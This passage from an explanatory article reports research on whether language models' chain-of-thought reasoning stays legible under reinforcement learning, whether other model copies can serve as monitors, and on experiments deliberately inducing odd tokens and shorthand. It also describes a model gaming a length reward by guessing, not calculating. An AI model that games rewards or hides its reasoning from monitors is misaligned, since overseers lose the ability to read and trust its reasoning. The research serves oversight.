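The examples also show that the drift was mild. In a problem about a dog's visit to the groomer, Llama called the $100 grooming price "the total cost of the dog", then subtracted the discount and reached the right answer. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. Both statements are wrong but easy to follow. A Gemma model given supervised training also made such a slip, writing "15 - 15 = 5" on its way to a correct answer. Sullivan and Koller note that none of their models became as illegible as the passage from GPT-5.

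Sullivan and Koller then replaced the three outside readers with other copies of the same model, trained by the same method from a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following each other than copies trained with supervision, but for Qwen they were better. From the Llama and Gemma results, Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifts in its own direction, so another copy of the model may not be a reliable monitor.

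This reasoning mattered for its content, unlike the rows of dots that help some models. When Sullivan and Koller gave a model the reasoning from a different problem of similar length, the average probability of its original answer fell in every case, by as much as 0.92 for one version of Qwen and as little as 0.05 for one version of Gemma. The models relied mostly on numbers and sums that anyone can read.

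### Odd tokens made on purpose

In January 2026, researchers reported on their attempts to make small models reason illegibly. They took two models trained on R1's output, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on maths problems.

The most effective method was to make the model choose its words more randomly during training. A language model chooses token i with a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ / T), where sᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. A token that scores 5 points less than the best one is 0.7% as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and 3.6% as likely at 1.5. Unusual tokens like this therefore appear about five times as often relative to the best one, and training can reinforce them if the answer is right.

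At a temperature of 1.5, with an extra reward for unpredictable text, words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" began to appear in the middle of calculations. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. In almost every example, the reasoning continued despite the odd words, and the steps needed for the answer remained in plain English. Sometimes an odd token replaced a name or the opening words of a step, but the answer didn't seem to depend on it.

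Several of the tokens appeared in runs with different random seeds. This suggests that they came from something in the starting model, because separate runs would be unlikely to produce the same code words independently. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or dropping the additional reward removed nearly all of them, but they appeared without that reward in a longer run on a larger set of problems.

The researchers also tried to force the models to develop a shorthand by limiting the length of their responses. The reward was

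1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.002 × (distance from the target length in tokens)

With a target of 10 tokens, a short training run reduced responses to about 270 tokens, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.8% with a 500-token target to 86.5%. A model trained for longer with a target of 50 learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped calculating. This strategy is sensible under the formula, because a 270-token response that is right 87% of the time scores an average of 0.87 − 0.44 = 0.43, and a 50-token guess would score more if it were right just 44% of the time. Lowering the target gradually gave responses of about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The text was still generally readable.

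A shorter spelling doesn't necessarily save tokens. When DeepSeek V3.2 solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens with such abbreviations and 89 with the full words. The model was probably copying how people take notes, where writing fewer letters saves effort. Sullivan and Koller, however, cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to condense text into a form that people could not read but models still could, with little loss.

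Finally, the January researchers reversed the usual KL penalty and rewarded a model for moving away from its original way of writing. The model solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks. When the researchers asked what the marks meant, it gave no sensible explanation. At a low temperature of 0.3, the reasoning often stayed entirely readable even with this reward.
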